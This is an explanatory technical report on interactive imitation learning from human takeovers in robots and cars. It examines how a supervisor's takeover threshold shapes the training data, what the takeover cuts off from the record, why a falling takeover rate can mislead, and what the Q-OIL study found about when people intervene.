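# Bias in learning from human takeovers: how the supervisor's threshold shapes the data

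## What is learning from human takeovers?

Learning from human takeovers is a way of training an automated system, usually a robot or a car. A person watches the system and takes control whenever its behaviour looks dangerous or unproductive, and the system then trains on the recorded data. The method is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Most research on the method uses simulated driving and robot manipulation.

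Suppose a car is learning to keep its lane with a person at the wheel. On a gentle bend, the car drifts towards the kerb. The person lets it drift for a moment, then steers back to the middle of the lane and lets go. The car's computer stores those few seconds of steering as an example of what to do near a kerb. A more nervous person would have steered half a second earlier, and the example would have begun further from the kerb. Neither person would have left a record of a wheel on the kerb, since both took over to prevent that. The timing of the takeover keeps the car safe, but it also determines what goes into the training data. The data leaves out situations the person judged too dangerous to allow, and the car may still get into them when it drives alone.

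The *learner* is the system in training, and the *supervisor* is the person, or in some experiments the program, watching it. A *takeover* is a period when the supervisor's actions replace the learner's. The *gate* is the rule, written or unwritten, that determines at each moment whether a takeover happens. Its *threshold* is the level of perceived risk, error or lack of progress at which control switches, so a low threshold means early takeovers.

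### Why copying an expert goes wrong

A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. For the car, a state might consist of its position, heading, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and an action is a steering angle and a speed. The simplest way to get a policy from a person is *behaviour cloning*, which means recording the person doing the task and then training the learner to reproduce the recorded actions. This can fail because of a change in the *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs in a dataset or when a policy runs. The training data contain the states that the expert's driving produced, but once the learner drives, its own actions produce the states. Any difference between these two state distributions is called *distribution shift*.

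*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly a cloned policy's errors can accumulate. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and errors have no after-effects, it will make about Tε errors over a task of T steps. But an error can carry the policy into a state for which it has no examples, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. The first error has a probability of about ε at each of the T steps and can lead to errors on up to T steps, so the expected total can grow as T²ε. On a task of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, the expected number of errors is 0.1 if they have no after-effects, but can be as high as 100 if they do.

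*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a driving example. A person who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so a cloned policy that receives the previous action as an input can score very well on recorded data by repeating that action. On the road, once the policy brakes by mistake, that action becomes the input for its next decision, and the car keeps braking.

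The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and practitioners have often found that cloning works. Spencer and colleagues explain why. If the learner's class of policies contains the expert's and there are enough data, cloning recovers the expert's policy, and they found that the standard benchmarks of the time were all of this easy kind. If the class is too limited but the expert at least occasionally visits every state that the learner will visit, the gap in performance between the learner and the expert grows only linearly with T, multiplied by a factor for how rare those visits are. The hard case is a learner that reaches states the expert never visits. More expert driving doesn't help then, because the learner needs somebody to show it what to do in those states.

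Later theory shows that compounding errors can be a more serious problem for robots. With discrete actions, compounding looks fairly mild, according to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). With continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint movements, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Expert data that cover the states well avoid this problem, but takeovers interfere with that coverage.

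### DAgger, and why people find it hard

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting expert labels for the states the learner visits. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on recorded expert runs, as in behaviour cloning. The learner then runs, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In an optional variant, the expert's action takes effect at each step with some probability, which shrinks from round to round, and the learner's action takes effect otherwise.

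The guarantee is that some policy in the resulting sequence exceeds the expert's cost by at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with T. But u can be as large as T when some mistakes can't be undone, and the advantage over cloning then disappears.

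The effect appears in Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. Ross and colleagues trained a kart on a human expert's steering and counted how often it fell off. More expert laps did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned Mario got stuck when he stood right against one.

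DAgger, though, asks human experts to do something odd, which is to say what they would do while something else is in control. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, with ten students who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more and, for comparison, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching half-speed video and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained with the labels succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for policies trained on demonstrations alone.

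The sample of ten people is small, and the result could be due to either poor labels or the clumsy robot reaching states that are harder to learn from. In a follow-up that tested only the labels, five of the participants drove the robot and then tried to reproduce their own controls in the labelling interface. The correlation between their original controls and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. So people do label badly when they are not in control, but the follow-up doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap bad labels explain.

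Using a coin flip to decide whether the human or the policy has control does not solve the problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feedback, and that a driver whose commands take effect only some of the time experiences something like a sluggish steering wheel and starts to overcorrect. Safety is also a concern, since DAgger leaves a half-trained policy in partial or complete control of a real vehicle.

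### HG-DAgger, step by step

Kelly and colleagues' answer, human-gated DAgger, gives the coin's job to the supervisor. It runs as follows:

1. The supervisor does the task alone, and the learner trains on the record by behaviour cloning. In the driving experiments this first dataset held 10,000 labelled actions.
2. The learner drives while the supervisor watches.
3. When the supervisor judges that the learner has entered an unsafe region, they take control, bring the car back to a safe and stable state, and hand control back. In between, their control is exclusive.
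4. For every step of the takeover, the system stores what the learner observed and what the supervisor did. It discards the stretches in which the learner drove.
5. The new examples join the old ones, a new learner trains on all of them, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

The driving experiments used five such rounds. Each yielded 2,000 labels except the last, which yielded fewer because the learner rarely needed rescuing by then. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, it never collided or left the road, while DAgger did each once and cloning collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues treat the real-car results as only suggestive, since the test covered just five obstacle layouts. They also note that the method does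 not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

HG-DAgger also outputs a safety threshold fitted from the takeovers. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks trained for the same task, and Kelly and colleagues measure the spread of the networks' proposed actions with a number they call *doubt*. Doubt should be high in states unlike those in the training data. The system logs the doubt each time the supervisor takes over, and the threshold, τ, is the mean of the last quarter of the log. Earlier entries are excluded because they come from policies that don't resemble the final one.

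τ worked well as a warning signal. When Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy in simulated states with doubt below τ, it collided about 0.6 times per kilometre, compared with about 7.5 times when it started in similar states with doubt above τ. But τ is not the supervisor's own threshold, because the supervisor reacts to the road and cannot see the networks disagree. τ only expresses the timing of the takeovers as a level of the learner's doubt, so a supervisor with different timing would have produced a different τ. Because τ is a mean, some of the takeovers used to compute it happened at lower doubt, in states that τ would classify as safe.

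### The mixed policy and its three records

During this kind of training neither the learner nor the supervisor alone produces the states. Kelly and colleagues write the gate as a function of the state only. More recent work also lets it depend on what the learner is about to do, which fits the kerb example better: a person may tolerate a car close to the kerb if it is already steering away. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use a gate g(s, a) that equals 1 if the supervisor rejects action a in state s, and 0 if they let it pass. With π_L for the learner's policy and π_S for the supervisor's, the policy that generates the data is

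$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \pi_L(a \mid s)\,[1 - g(s,a)] + \pi_S(a \mid s)\,G(s)$$

where G(s) is the total probability that the learner proposes something the supervisor rejects:

$$G(s) = \int g(s,a')\,\pi_L(a' \mid s)\,da'$$

The learner's action goes ahead if the gate accepts it, and otherwise the supervisor acts. Suppose that near the kerb the learner steers straight with probability 0.7 and towards the kerb with probability 0.3, and that the supervisor rejects only the second action and always responds by steering away. Then G, the probability of a takeover, is 0.3, and the car goes straight 70% of the time and away from the kerb 30% of the time. It never steers towards the kerb, although without the supervisor the learner still would 30% of the time. With a lower threshold, the supervisor rejects more actions (g = 1) and so acts more often, which also shifts the state distribution.

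The formula slightly simplifies real takeovers. Its gate always has the same output for the same state and action, and it is evaluated again at each step, whereas a real takeover lasts until the supervisor returns control.

What a training method can learn depends on which parts of the record it keeps. *Takeover data* are the states and supervisor actions recorded during takeovers, and HG-DAgger adds only these to its initial demonstrations. *Autonomous data* are the states and learner actions recorded while the supervisor let the learner act. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, keep these too, reasoning that a supervisor who does not step in agrees with what the learner is doing. This assumes too much, since the supervisor may have disliked the action but not quite enough to take over, or may not have reacted yet.

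A *preference pair* is a state with two actions, one marked as preferred to the other. Takeovers supply such pairs with little extra effort, because the learner's policy can keep proposing actions while the supervisor drives, and the system can store each proposal alongside the supervisor's action. Only the supervisor's action takes effect, so nobody observes where the rejected one would have led. Cai and colleagues also attach the same preference to a number of predicted future states, and that number is the *preference horizon*.

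### Where the practice stands in 2026

Much of the newest work uses takeovers to fine-tune large pretrained robot policies. These are mostly vision-language-action models, which connect visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies HG-DAgger almost unchanged to a robot that folds clothes, except that the operator steps in not only when there is danger but also when the robot's state is "clearly suboptimal". It treats a falling rate of takeovers as a sign that the robot needs less further teaching, but the rate would also fall if the supervisor became more tolerant.

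Other projects change what happens around the moment of takeover. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), a paper on robot hands, the operator can rewind the robot by up to five seconds before taking control, which then shifts to the operator gradually over two seconds. The correction can therefore start from an earlier state than the one that prompted the takeover. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample the corrective segments more often during training and report success rates 25% higher on average than with offline fine-tuning alone.

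Researchers also increasingly doubt whether robots should copy takeovers at all. *ROVE* (2026) reports that operators of humanoid robots are often hesitant or inefficient when they step in. It therefore uses data of mixed quality to learn a *value function*, which estimates the future reward to expect from a state or an action. *BEE* (2026) keeps a robot close to the human correction only along the dimensions of movement where people correct consistently. *DreamVLA* (2026) collects successful expert recoveries that start from states in the learner's failed runs. A timely takeover would have kept states of this kind out of the data.

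## How does the takeover threshold change which states are recorded?

A takeover shapes the record in two ways. It selects which of the visited states come with an example of the right action, and it cuts off whatever the learner would have done next. The threshold affects both. Following its effects means keeping four state distributions apart:

- d_L, the learner's own distribution, is how often each state occurs when the learner runs alone. These are the states it has to cope with after training.
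- d_mix, the supervised distribution, is how often each state occurs while a supervisor watches and sometimes takes control.
- d_T, the takeover distribution, is how often each state occurs in the takeover data.
- d_P, the preference distribution, is how often each state occurs in the preference pairs.

The examples that HG-DAgger adds come from d_T, but the learner then faces d_L. The gate connects the takeover data to the states that occur under supervision. If G(s) is again the probability of a takeover in state s, then

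$$d_T(s) = \frac{d_{\text{mix}}(s)\,G(s)}{p}, \qquad p = \sum_{s} d_{\text{mix}}(s)\,G(s)$$

where p is the takeover rate, the share of all steps in which the supervisor has control. The factor G(s) is the selection. The cutting-off is less visible, because it happens inside d_mix: a state that lies beyond the usual takeover point has few visits under supervision, or none. Someone who knew G could in principle correct for the selection by reweighting the data, but no weight brings back a state that never occurred.

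*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines selection bias as choosing training data in a way that makes the dataset unrepresentative of the target population. Its example is an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to find them in paintings. Takeovers differ from this example because they prevent some states from occurring at all, whereas the paintings exist even if nobody collects them.

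A standard measure of the gap between two distributions P and Q is the *total variation distance*:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\,|P(s)-Q(s)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. Cai and colleagues use it to compare the states in their preference pairs with the states the learner visits alone.

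### A worked example

The following example is invented for this report. A car's state is its offset from the centre of the lane, a whole number from 0 to 4. At each step the learner either drifts one place outward or returns to 0, with probability 1/2 each. If the car reaches offset 5, it crashes and restarts at 0.

When the learner drives alone, each offset is half as common as the one before it. The shares for offsets 0 to 4 are 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31, and the car crashes once every 62 steps on average.

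If a supervisor always takes over at offset 2 and steers back to 0 in one step, the car spends 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of its time at offsets 0, 1 and 2. It never reaches offsets 3 and 4, where the learner alone would spend 3/31 of its time, or about 10%. The supervised distribution is still fairly close to the learner's own, at a total variation distance of 3/31. But the takeover data all lie at offset 2, where the learner alone would spend only 4/31 of its time, so their distance from the learner's own distribution is 27/31.

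If the supervisor waits until offset 4, the supervised distribution matches the learner's own exactly, because the learner always goes from offset 4 to 0, either by returning or by crashing and restarting. But takeovers fall from one step in 7 to one in 31, and each comes one step from a crash. The table gives the results for every possible takeover point.

| Takeover at offset | Steps per takeover | Share of the learner's own time in states that no longer occur | Chance that the learner would have crashed before returning to 0 | Distance of takeover data from the learner's own distribution |
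|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7/31 | 1/16 | 23/31 |
| 2 | 7 | 3/31 | 1/8 | 27/31 |
| 3 | 15 | 1/31 | 1/4 | 29/31 |
| 4 | 31 | 0 | 1/2 | 30/31 |

A higher threshold therefore brings the visited states closer to the learner's own but moves the takeover data further away, because a one-step takeover produces a label at only one offset, and later takeovers happen at rarer offsets. Longer takeovers can bring the takeover data closer instead. If the supervisor steered back one place at a time, a takeover at offset 4 would produce labels at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the distance would be about 0.52, compared with 0.61 for a takeover at offset 2. Real takeovers usually last longer than one step. Cai and colleagues' simulated driving supervisor steps in when a forecast of the next ten steps contains a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving, and then keeps control for all ten steps.

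Preference pairs can include states that the takeover prevented. For the supervisor who steps in at offset 2, half of the takeovers happen when the learner was about to return to 0 anyway, so the two actions are the same and there is nothing to rank. In the other half, the learner was about to drift outward, and the system can store a preference for returning over drifting. With a preference horizon of two steps, it attaches the same preference to the predicted offsets 3 and 4. If the pairs lie equally at offsets 2, 3 and 4, their distance from the learner's own distribution is 24/31, slightly better than the 27/31 of the takeover data. However, the labels at offsets 3 and 4 are assumptions, because the supervisor was never observed there.

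The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot experiment that suggests how much coverage can matter. Researchers trained two specialist policies that could both pick up a cube every time, then used 200 successful runs from each to train a separate generalist policy. One specialist had taken over after the generalist had acted for a random number of steps, so its runs included recoveries from states that the generalist reaches by itself. The generalist trained on those runs succeeded in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 16 of 30 for the one trained on the other specialist's runs. Unlike human takeovers, these were made by a policy, and their timing was random rather than based on risk. But the two datasets were the same size and contained only successes, so the difference in coverage plausibly explains most of the gap.

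The timing of a takeover can matter for the same reason. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compared takeover times on a simulated drawer-opening task, using the same amount of expert data. It reports a success rate after training of 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80.

Learners that train on the results of their own actions miss different states, those where the supervisor takes over. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses policy-gradient methods, which make a learner's actions more or less likely according to how well they turned out. During a takeover the learner's action has no effect, so it learns nothing from that step. In the lane example, such a learner would train at offsets 0 and 1 and remain unreliable at offset 2, where it most needs to improve. A common remedy is to also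 train it to imitate the supervisor's actions.

### What the takeover cuts off

The missing states can mislead people who study the record, as well as the learner. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) gives an example from Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, in which a software copilot sometimes overrides the pilot. Over 100 episodes, the states with and without an intervention differed notably in height, vertical speed and angle. Angular speed was not among them, even though a fast spin means the craft is out of control, because the copilot stepped in before a spin could develop. Someone searching the record for signs of danger could easily conclude that spin is unimportant.

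A takeover also changes the outcome of the episode. If a robot's grasp starts to slip and a person completes the lift, the episode ends in success, and a learner that credits the whole episode will reinforce the grasp that slipped. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a value function that gives the learner's earlier actions no credit for success after a takeover. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) applies the outcome only to the stretch after the learner regains control. This avoids false credit, but the person chose the state where that stretch starts, so success is weak evidence about what the learner would have done from the state that prompted the takeover.

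Any such remedy needs a log of who had control and when. Gao and colleagues would also log what triggered each takeover and which action the learner proposed, because a person who pulls the robot away from danger teaches something different from a person who finishes the task. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, trained robots on household tasks and labelled every frame as demonstration, takeover, autonomous, or one of the 15 frames before a takeover, which show what the learner was doing just before the person took over.

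Simulation can estimate a little of what would have happened without a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, which develops driverless cars, uses simulation to analyse *disengagements*, the industry's term for switches out of automated driving. The simulation uses the real movements of the car and other road users up to the disengagement, then predicts the next few seconds as if the operator had not stepped in. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five of the reported manual disengagements would otherwise have ended in a collision, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

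The other four in five were not necessarily mistakes. Near misses are worth preventing too, and an operator has to decide before knowing which kind of event is coming. Even in the lane example, where the supervisor knows exactly where the car is, a takeover at offset 2 prevents a crash only one time in eight.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

The *actual risk* in a state is the probability that the learner would fail if it carried on. Supervisors can't observe this, so they act on *perceived risk*, their own estimate of it. *MILE* (2025), which models how people intervene, assumes that the operator predicts whether the robot might fail without seeing the action it is about to take. Supervisors sometimes intervene for reasons other than risk. The eight people who supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL* (2026) also stepped in when the robot was making too little progress.

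The takeover point alone isn't enough to infer a person's tolerance for risk. In the lane example, the chance that the current drift ends in a crash is 1/8 at offset 2 and 1/4 at offset 3. A person who judges risk accurately and acts once it reaches 1/8 takes over at offset 2. A person who is willing to wait until 1/4 but believes every risk is twice its true size also takes over at offset 2. A person who notices the danger at offset 2 but reacts one step late takes over at offset 3, or not at all if the learner has already returned to the centre. This produces the same record as a supervisor who reacts promptly but has a higher threshold.

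When a supervisor takes over late, the data lacks a demonstration of how to prevent the initial error, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out. The supervisor then has to keep intervening until a takeover comes early enough to provide one.

#### False alarms

A *false alarm* is a takeover in a state that the learner would have handled. The extra label may be harmless, but the takeover also keeps the learner's own recovery out of the data. When the supervisor takes over at offset 2, the learner would have returned to the centre without crashing seven times out of eight. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that when the supervisor takes over too readily, the learner gets little chance to find out what it can't yet do.

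A gate can be strict enough to interrupt even an expert. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) deliberately included such gates in its Lunar Lander experiments. It used three rules for vertical speed, and the states where they triggered a takeover had no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap with the states that an expert policy visits. Where there is overlap, a takeover does not show that the learner has gone somewhere an expert wouldn't.

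*DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements to improve driving policies, separates out cases in which a driver takes over for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as certain obstacles on the road. A system that treats every takeover as evidence of a bad action would penalise acceptable driving in these cases.

#### Missed hazards

The opposite error is to let a dangerous state pass. Suppose the supervisor misses one in five arrivals at offset 2 and doesn't step in later in that drift. The car then spends about 2% of its time at offsets 3 and 4, compared with none with a perfectly attentive supervisor and about 10% when the learner drives alone. It also crashes about once every 286 steps.

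The record now includes some of the missing states, but without corrections. The only actions stored at offsets 3 and 4 are the learner's own, and half of those drift further outward. A training method that treats the lack of a takeover as approval, as Peng and colleagues' method does, will count those drifts as good driving.

When the supervisor's attention lapses, the other four arrivals at offset 2 still receive a label. But some hazards are invisible to the supervisor, such as ice under the wheels, or a gripper pressing too hard when the operator has only a camera view. Lowering the threshold does not help with these, because the supervisor perceives no risk to compare with it. The learner then enters such states without protection and receives no correction in them.

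### How the selection changes during training

The learner changes from round to round. Suppose training reduces the probability of an outward drift in the lane example from 1/2 to 1/5. With takeovers still at offset 2, the shares of supervised steps at offsets 0, 1 and 2 become 25/31, 5/31 and 1/31. A thousand supervised steps now produce about 32 takeovers, down from about 143. HG-DAgger adds new examples to the old ones, so with equal amounts of supervision, most of the takeover data would still come from the earlier, worse learner.

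In real tasks, takeovers also shift to different parts of the task. Ai and colleagues had a robot pack books into a basket. By the fourth round, takeovers had become much less common around picking up the books but were still frequent around picking up the basket, possibly because the robot has to coordinate both grippers with its base and torso. The newest data are therefore concentrated in the parts of the task the robot still can't do.

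Retraining the policy between rounds of data collection seems to help. On two simulated tasks, Ai and colleagues compared four rounds of 25 episodes, with retraining after each round, against a single batch of 100 episodes collected while supervising the original policy. The four rounds led to success rates 3.6 and 10 percentage points higher. The 10-point difference is less certain than it looks, because the single batch's success rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points across evaluation runs. In these simulations, a person decided when to take over, but a program made the corrections.

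Retraining can also change which states the learner reaches. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) argues that leaving out the autonomous data can substantially change the next policy and its distribution of failures. It therefore keeps both the autonomous data and the human corrections, but weights them differently. Corrections that addressed the old policy's failures may not fit the new policy's failures as well.

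The supervisor's threshold can also change. A person who has watched the car recover from offset 2 many times may start waiting until offset 3 or 4 to take over. The takeover data would then come from more dangerous states, even though the learner had not changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that drivers may disengage less often as they come to trust a vehicle, even if the system is unchanged.

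The driving records contain little direct evidence of how the takeover threshold changes which states are recorded. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites earlier work in which the monthly number of automatic disengagements correlated strongly with the monthly number of manual ones, and takes this as a sign of test operators' trust in the cars. But both numbers would also tend to rise in months with more driving, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of trust.

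Thresholds also differ between people, and a dataset may mix several of them. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) does not use interactive imitation learning, partly because it works well only when interventions are consistent, and average drivers on ordinary roads were not expected to intervene consistently.

### Why a falling takeover rate is ambiguous

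A falling takeover rate may not mean that the learner has improved, because the rate also depends on when the supervisor acts. In the lane example, the improved learner, which drifts outward with probability 1/5, needs a takeover once in 31 steps if the supervisor acts at offset 2. The original learner, which drifts outward with probability 1/2, needs one equally often if the supervisor waits until offset 4. Without takeovers, the improved learner would crash about once in 3,900 steps, and the original learner once in 62.

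Inattention also lowers the takeover rate. The supervisor who overlooks one arrival in five takes over about once in 9 steps instead of once in 7, even though the learner has not improved. Gao and colleagues caution that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. Counting failures would reveal the inattention, because that supervisor's car sometimes crashes, but it would not reveal that a supervisor waits until offset 4, because that supervisor prevents every crash.

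The same problem affects tests of automated cars on public roads. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. In some disengagements the car detects a fault or danger and hands over control, and in others the driver steps in although the car has detected nothing. In both cases, safety depends on the driver reacting quickly and correctly. A trend in the rate therefore combines changes in the driving software, the car's safety subsystems and the drivers' ability to supervise. The rate also depends on where the cars are driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that the lowest rate for any manufacturer in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, but notes that driving mainly on controlled-access highways is likely to produce a lower rate than driving on crowded city streets.

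Comparing supervisors has similar pitfalls. In Ai and colleagues' operator study, three people supervised a robot arm as it learned to hang up a mug. In the first round, one of them had control for 34.6% of the time and the other two for about 16%. The first person may have taken over earlier or needed longer to make each correction. By the third round, the cumulative shares had fallen by very different amounts, to 19.9% for the first person and to 11.8% and 14.7% for the others.

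The most direct way to check whether the learner has improved is to test it without takeovers. Ai and colleagues did this across eight simulated and real tasks. The average time under takeover per episode fell by 72% over four rounds, and unassisted success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%. The learner clearly improved, but the test can't show how much of the drop in takeover time was due to that improvement, because the operators may also have become more tolerant.

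The location of the takeovers is another clue. In the lane example, the improved learner's takeovers all happen at offset 2, while those of the original learner with the more patient supervisor all happen at offset 4. But this comparison needs a measure of danger that doesn't depend on the supervisor's judgement. Lane offset is roughly such a measure, but there is no obvious equivalent for a half-folded shirt.

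## What makes real supervisors take over?

In the lane example, the supervisor stepped in whenever the car reached a given offset. Many simulated supervisors are equally simple. In *RLIF* (2023), for instance, a program compares the learner's current action with what a reference policy would do, and takes over if the action is worse by more than a set margin. A larger margin makes the supervisor more tolerant, but its decision never depends on what happened earlier. *RLIF* acknowledges that this may not fully represent how people behave, and so also tests its method with a person supervising a real robot.

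*Q-OIL* compares gates of this kind with a record of what people did.

### The Q-OIL experiment

Eight people who already knew how to operate robots by remote control supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs, one for each person on each task, produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), of which about 40,000 came from takeovers. To limit variation, the researchers kept the arm's starting position and the goal the same throughout each task.

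To score the robot's behaviour, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, and estimated its value functions, V* and Q*. The only reward came at the end of a successful attempt, so V* is high in states from which the reference policy would soon finish. They measured the quality of a single action by dividing its value by the value of the best action in the same state. This ratio was nearly the same in states where people took over as in states where they didn't. The change in V* over the last several steps distinguished these states better, because takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in V*. For every participant and every task, this change was lower before takeovers than elsewhere.

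This is good evidence against the *RLIF* gate as a description of people, but weaker evidence against a threshold on risk. Q* is the value of taking one action and then following the reference policy, so a single poor action often changes it little. With the paper's discount of 0.99 per step, wasting one step lowers the value by only 1%. But the learner will not follow the reference policy afterwards, and the actual risk depends on what it does next. The experiment did not measure that risk, so it can't rule out that people were responding to it.

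Slow reactions could also make the recent past look more important than it is. If a person moves the mouse a few steps after deciding to intervene, the takeover comes later than the drop in value that prompted it, even if the decision depended on a single state.

### How much the progress gate explains

From these results the researchers built a gate that depends on progress over the last k steps:

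$$\Delta = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}), \qquad g = \begin{cases} \alpha, & \Delta < \delta \\ \beta, & \Delta \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

Here Δ is the progress up to step t, g is the probability that the supervisor intervenes at that step, δ is the threshold for progress, and α and β allow for people not always responding in the same way. The researchers tried every window k from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds δ between −0.5 and 0.5. The human data were best matched by k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

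Because the threshold is negative, the gate detects setbacks rather than stalls. Suppose V* is 0.60, which at a discount of 0.99 puts the robot about 51 steps from finishing. If the robot makes no progress for nine steps, V* is still 0.60 and the condition is not met. To meet it, V* has to fall below 0.442, about 81 steps from finishing, as it might if the robot dropped the object it was carrying.

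The researchers then tested how well three gates predicted interventions in human data set aside for testing. *Precision* is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and *recall* is the share of real interventions that the gate predicted. The random gate intervenes at the same rate as people did, so its precision implies that people intervened at about 84 steps in every 1,000. The last two columns of the table use that rate to convert the scores into counts.

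| Gate | Precision | Recall | Interventions predicted, out of 84 | Wrong predictions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 51 | 239 |
| Action quality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 38 | 293 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 7 | 77 |

The progress gate is clearly the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong and it misses about 40% of interventions. Some of the error may come from differences between people, since the researchers fitted a single window and threshold to all participants and tasks. Some may come from V*, which participants couldn't see and which may not match what looks like progress on a screen.

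The paper doesn't explain why takeovers account for about 20% of the transitions in the whole dataset but 8.4% in the test. It also describes both the data used to choose k and δ and the test data as held-out, without stating whether they were the same data. If they were, the progress gate's scores overstate its performance.

### Did the participants have instructions to watch for progress?

According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. The paper does not include their instructions, so this could describe what they chose to do or what the researchers asked them to do. If the instructions mentioned progress, they would have helped produce the main finding.

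The user study in *MILE* gave people no instructions on how often to intervene. With a real robot, participants had control roughly 30–40% of the time, well above the 20% in the Q-OIL data, although the robots and tasks also differed. A high rate alone doesn't show whether people were reacting to danger, slow progress or something else.

### How good are the corrections?

Q-OIL's researchers also scored what people did once they had control. For sparse rewards like these, a value can be converted into an expected number of steps to the goal. If n(s, a) is the number of steps after taking action a in state s, and a* is the best action, then the suboptimality of a is

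$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

A score of 1 is ideal, and a score of 2 means the action doubles the time to the goal. Actions during takeovers had a mean score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations of the whole task. In 30.1% of takeover segments, the robot ended up further from the goal by this measure than when the person took control. In 83.0% of segments, it made slower progress than the reference policy would have made.

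These scores are probably somewhat harsh. A person who wants to grasp an object from the left will score badly if the reference policy grasps it from the right, even if both approaches work. The mean is also sensitive to delays near the end of a task. An action that wastes four steps when the goal is two steps away scores 3. Takeovers also tend to start in awkward states, whereas demonstrations start from the beginning.

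Even so, the person's correction had a higher Q* than the robot's action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. A learner that copies every takeover will therefore copy many actions that were no better than its own. Q-OIL's learning method instead uses corrections as hints about what to explore.

### Why the choice of simulated supervisor matters

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers usually develop training methods with simulated supervisors. If the simulated supervisor steps in at unrealistic moments, the method that works best in simulation may not work best with people.

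Q-OIL tested this by having four people supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks, 48 runs in total, and ranking the methods by final success rate. It then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors that used the progress, action-quality and random gates. These supervisors made their corrections with a partly trained policy that succeeded in about 50–70% of attempts, to reflect the imperfect corrections of real people.

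The order of the methods changed with the gate. HG-DAgger did comparatively well with the action-quality gate. HIL, a reinforcement learning method that adds takeovers to the learner's own experience, did better with the random gate than with the action-quality gate. Only the progress gate put all six methods in the same order as the human supervisors did. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

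$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The progress gate had a perfect score of 1. With six methods, swapping two neighbours would have reduced it to 0.94.

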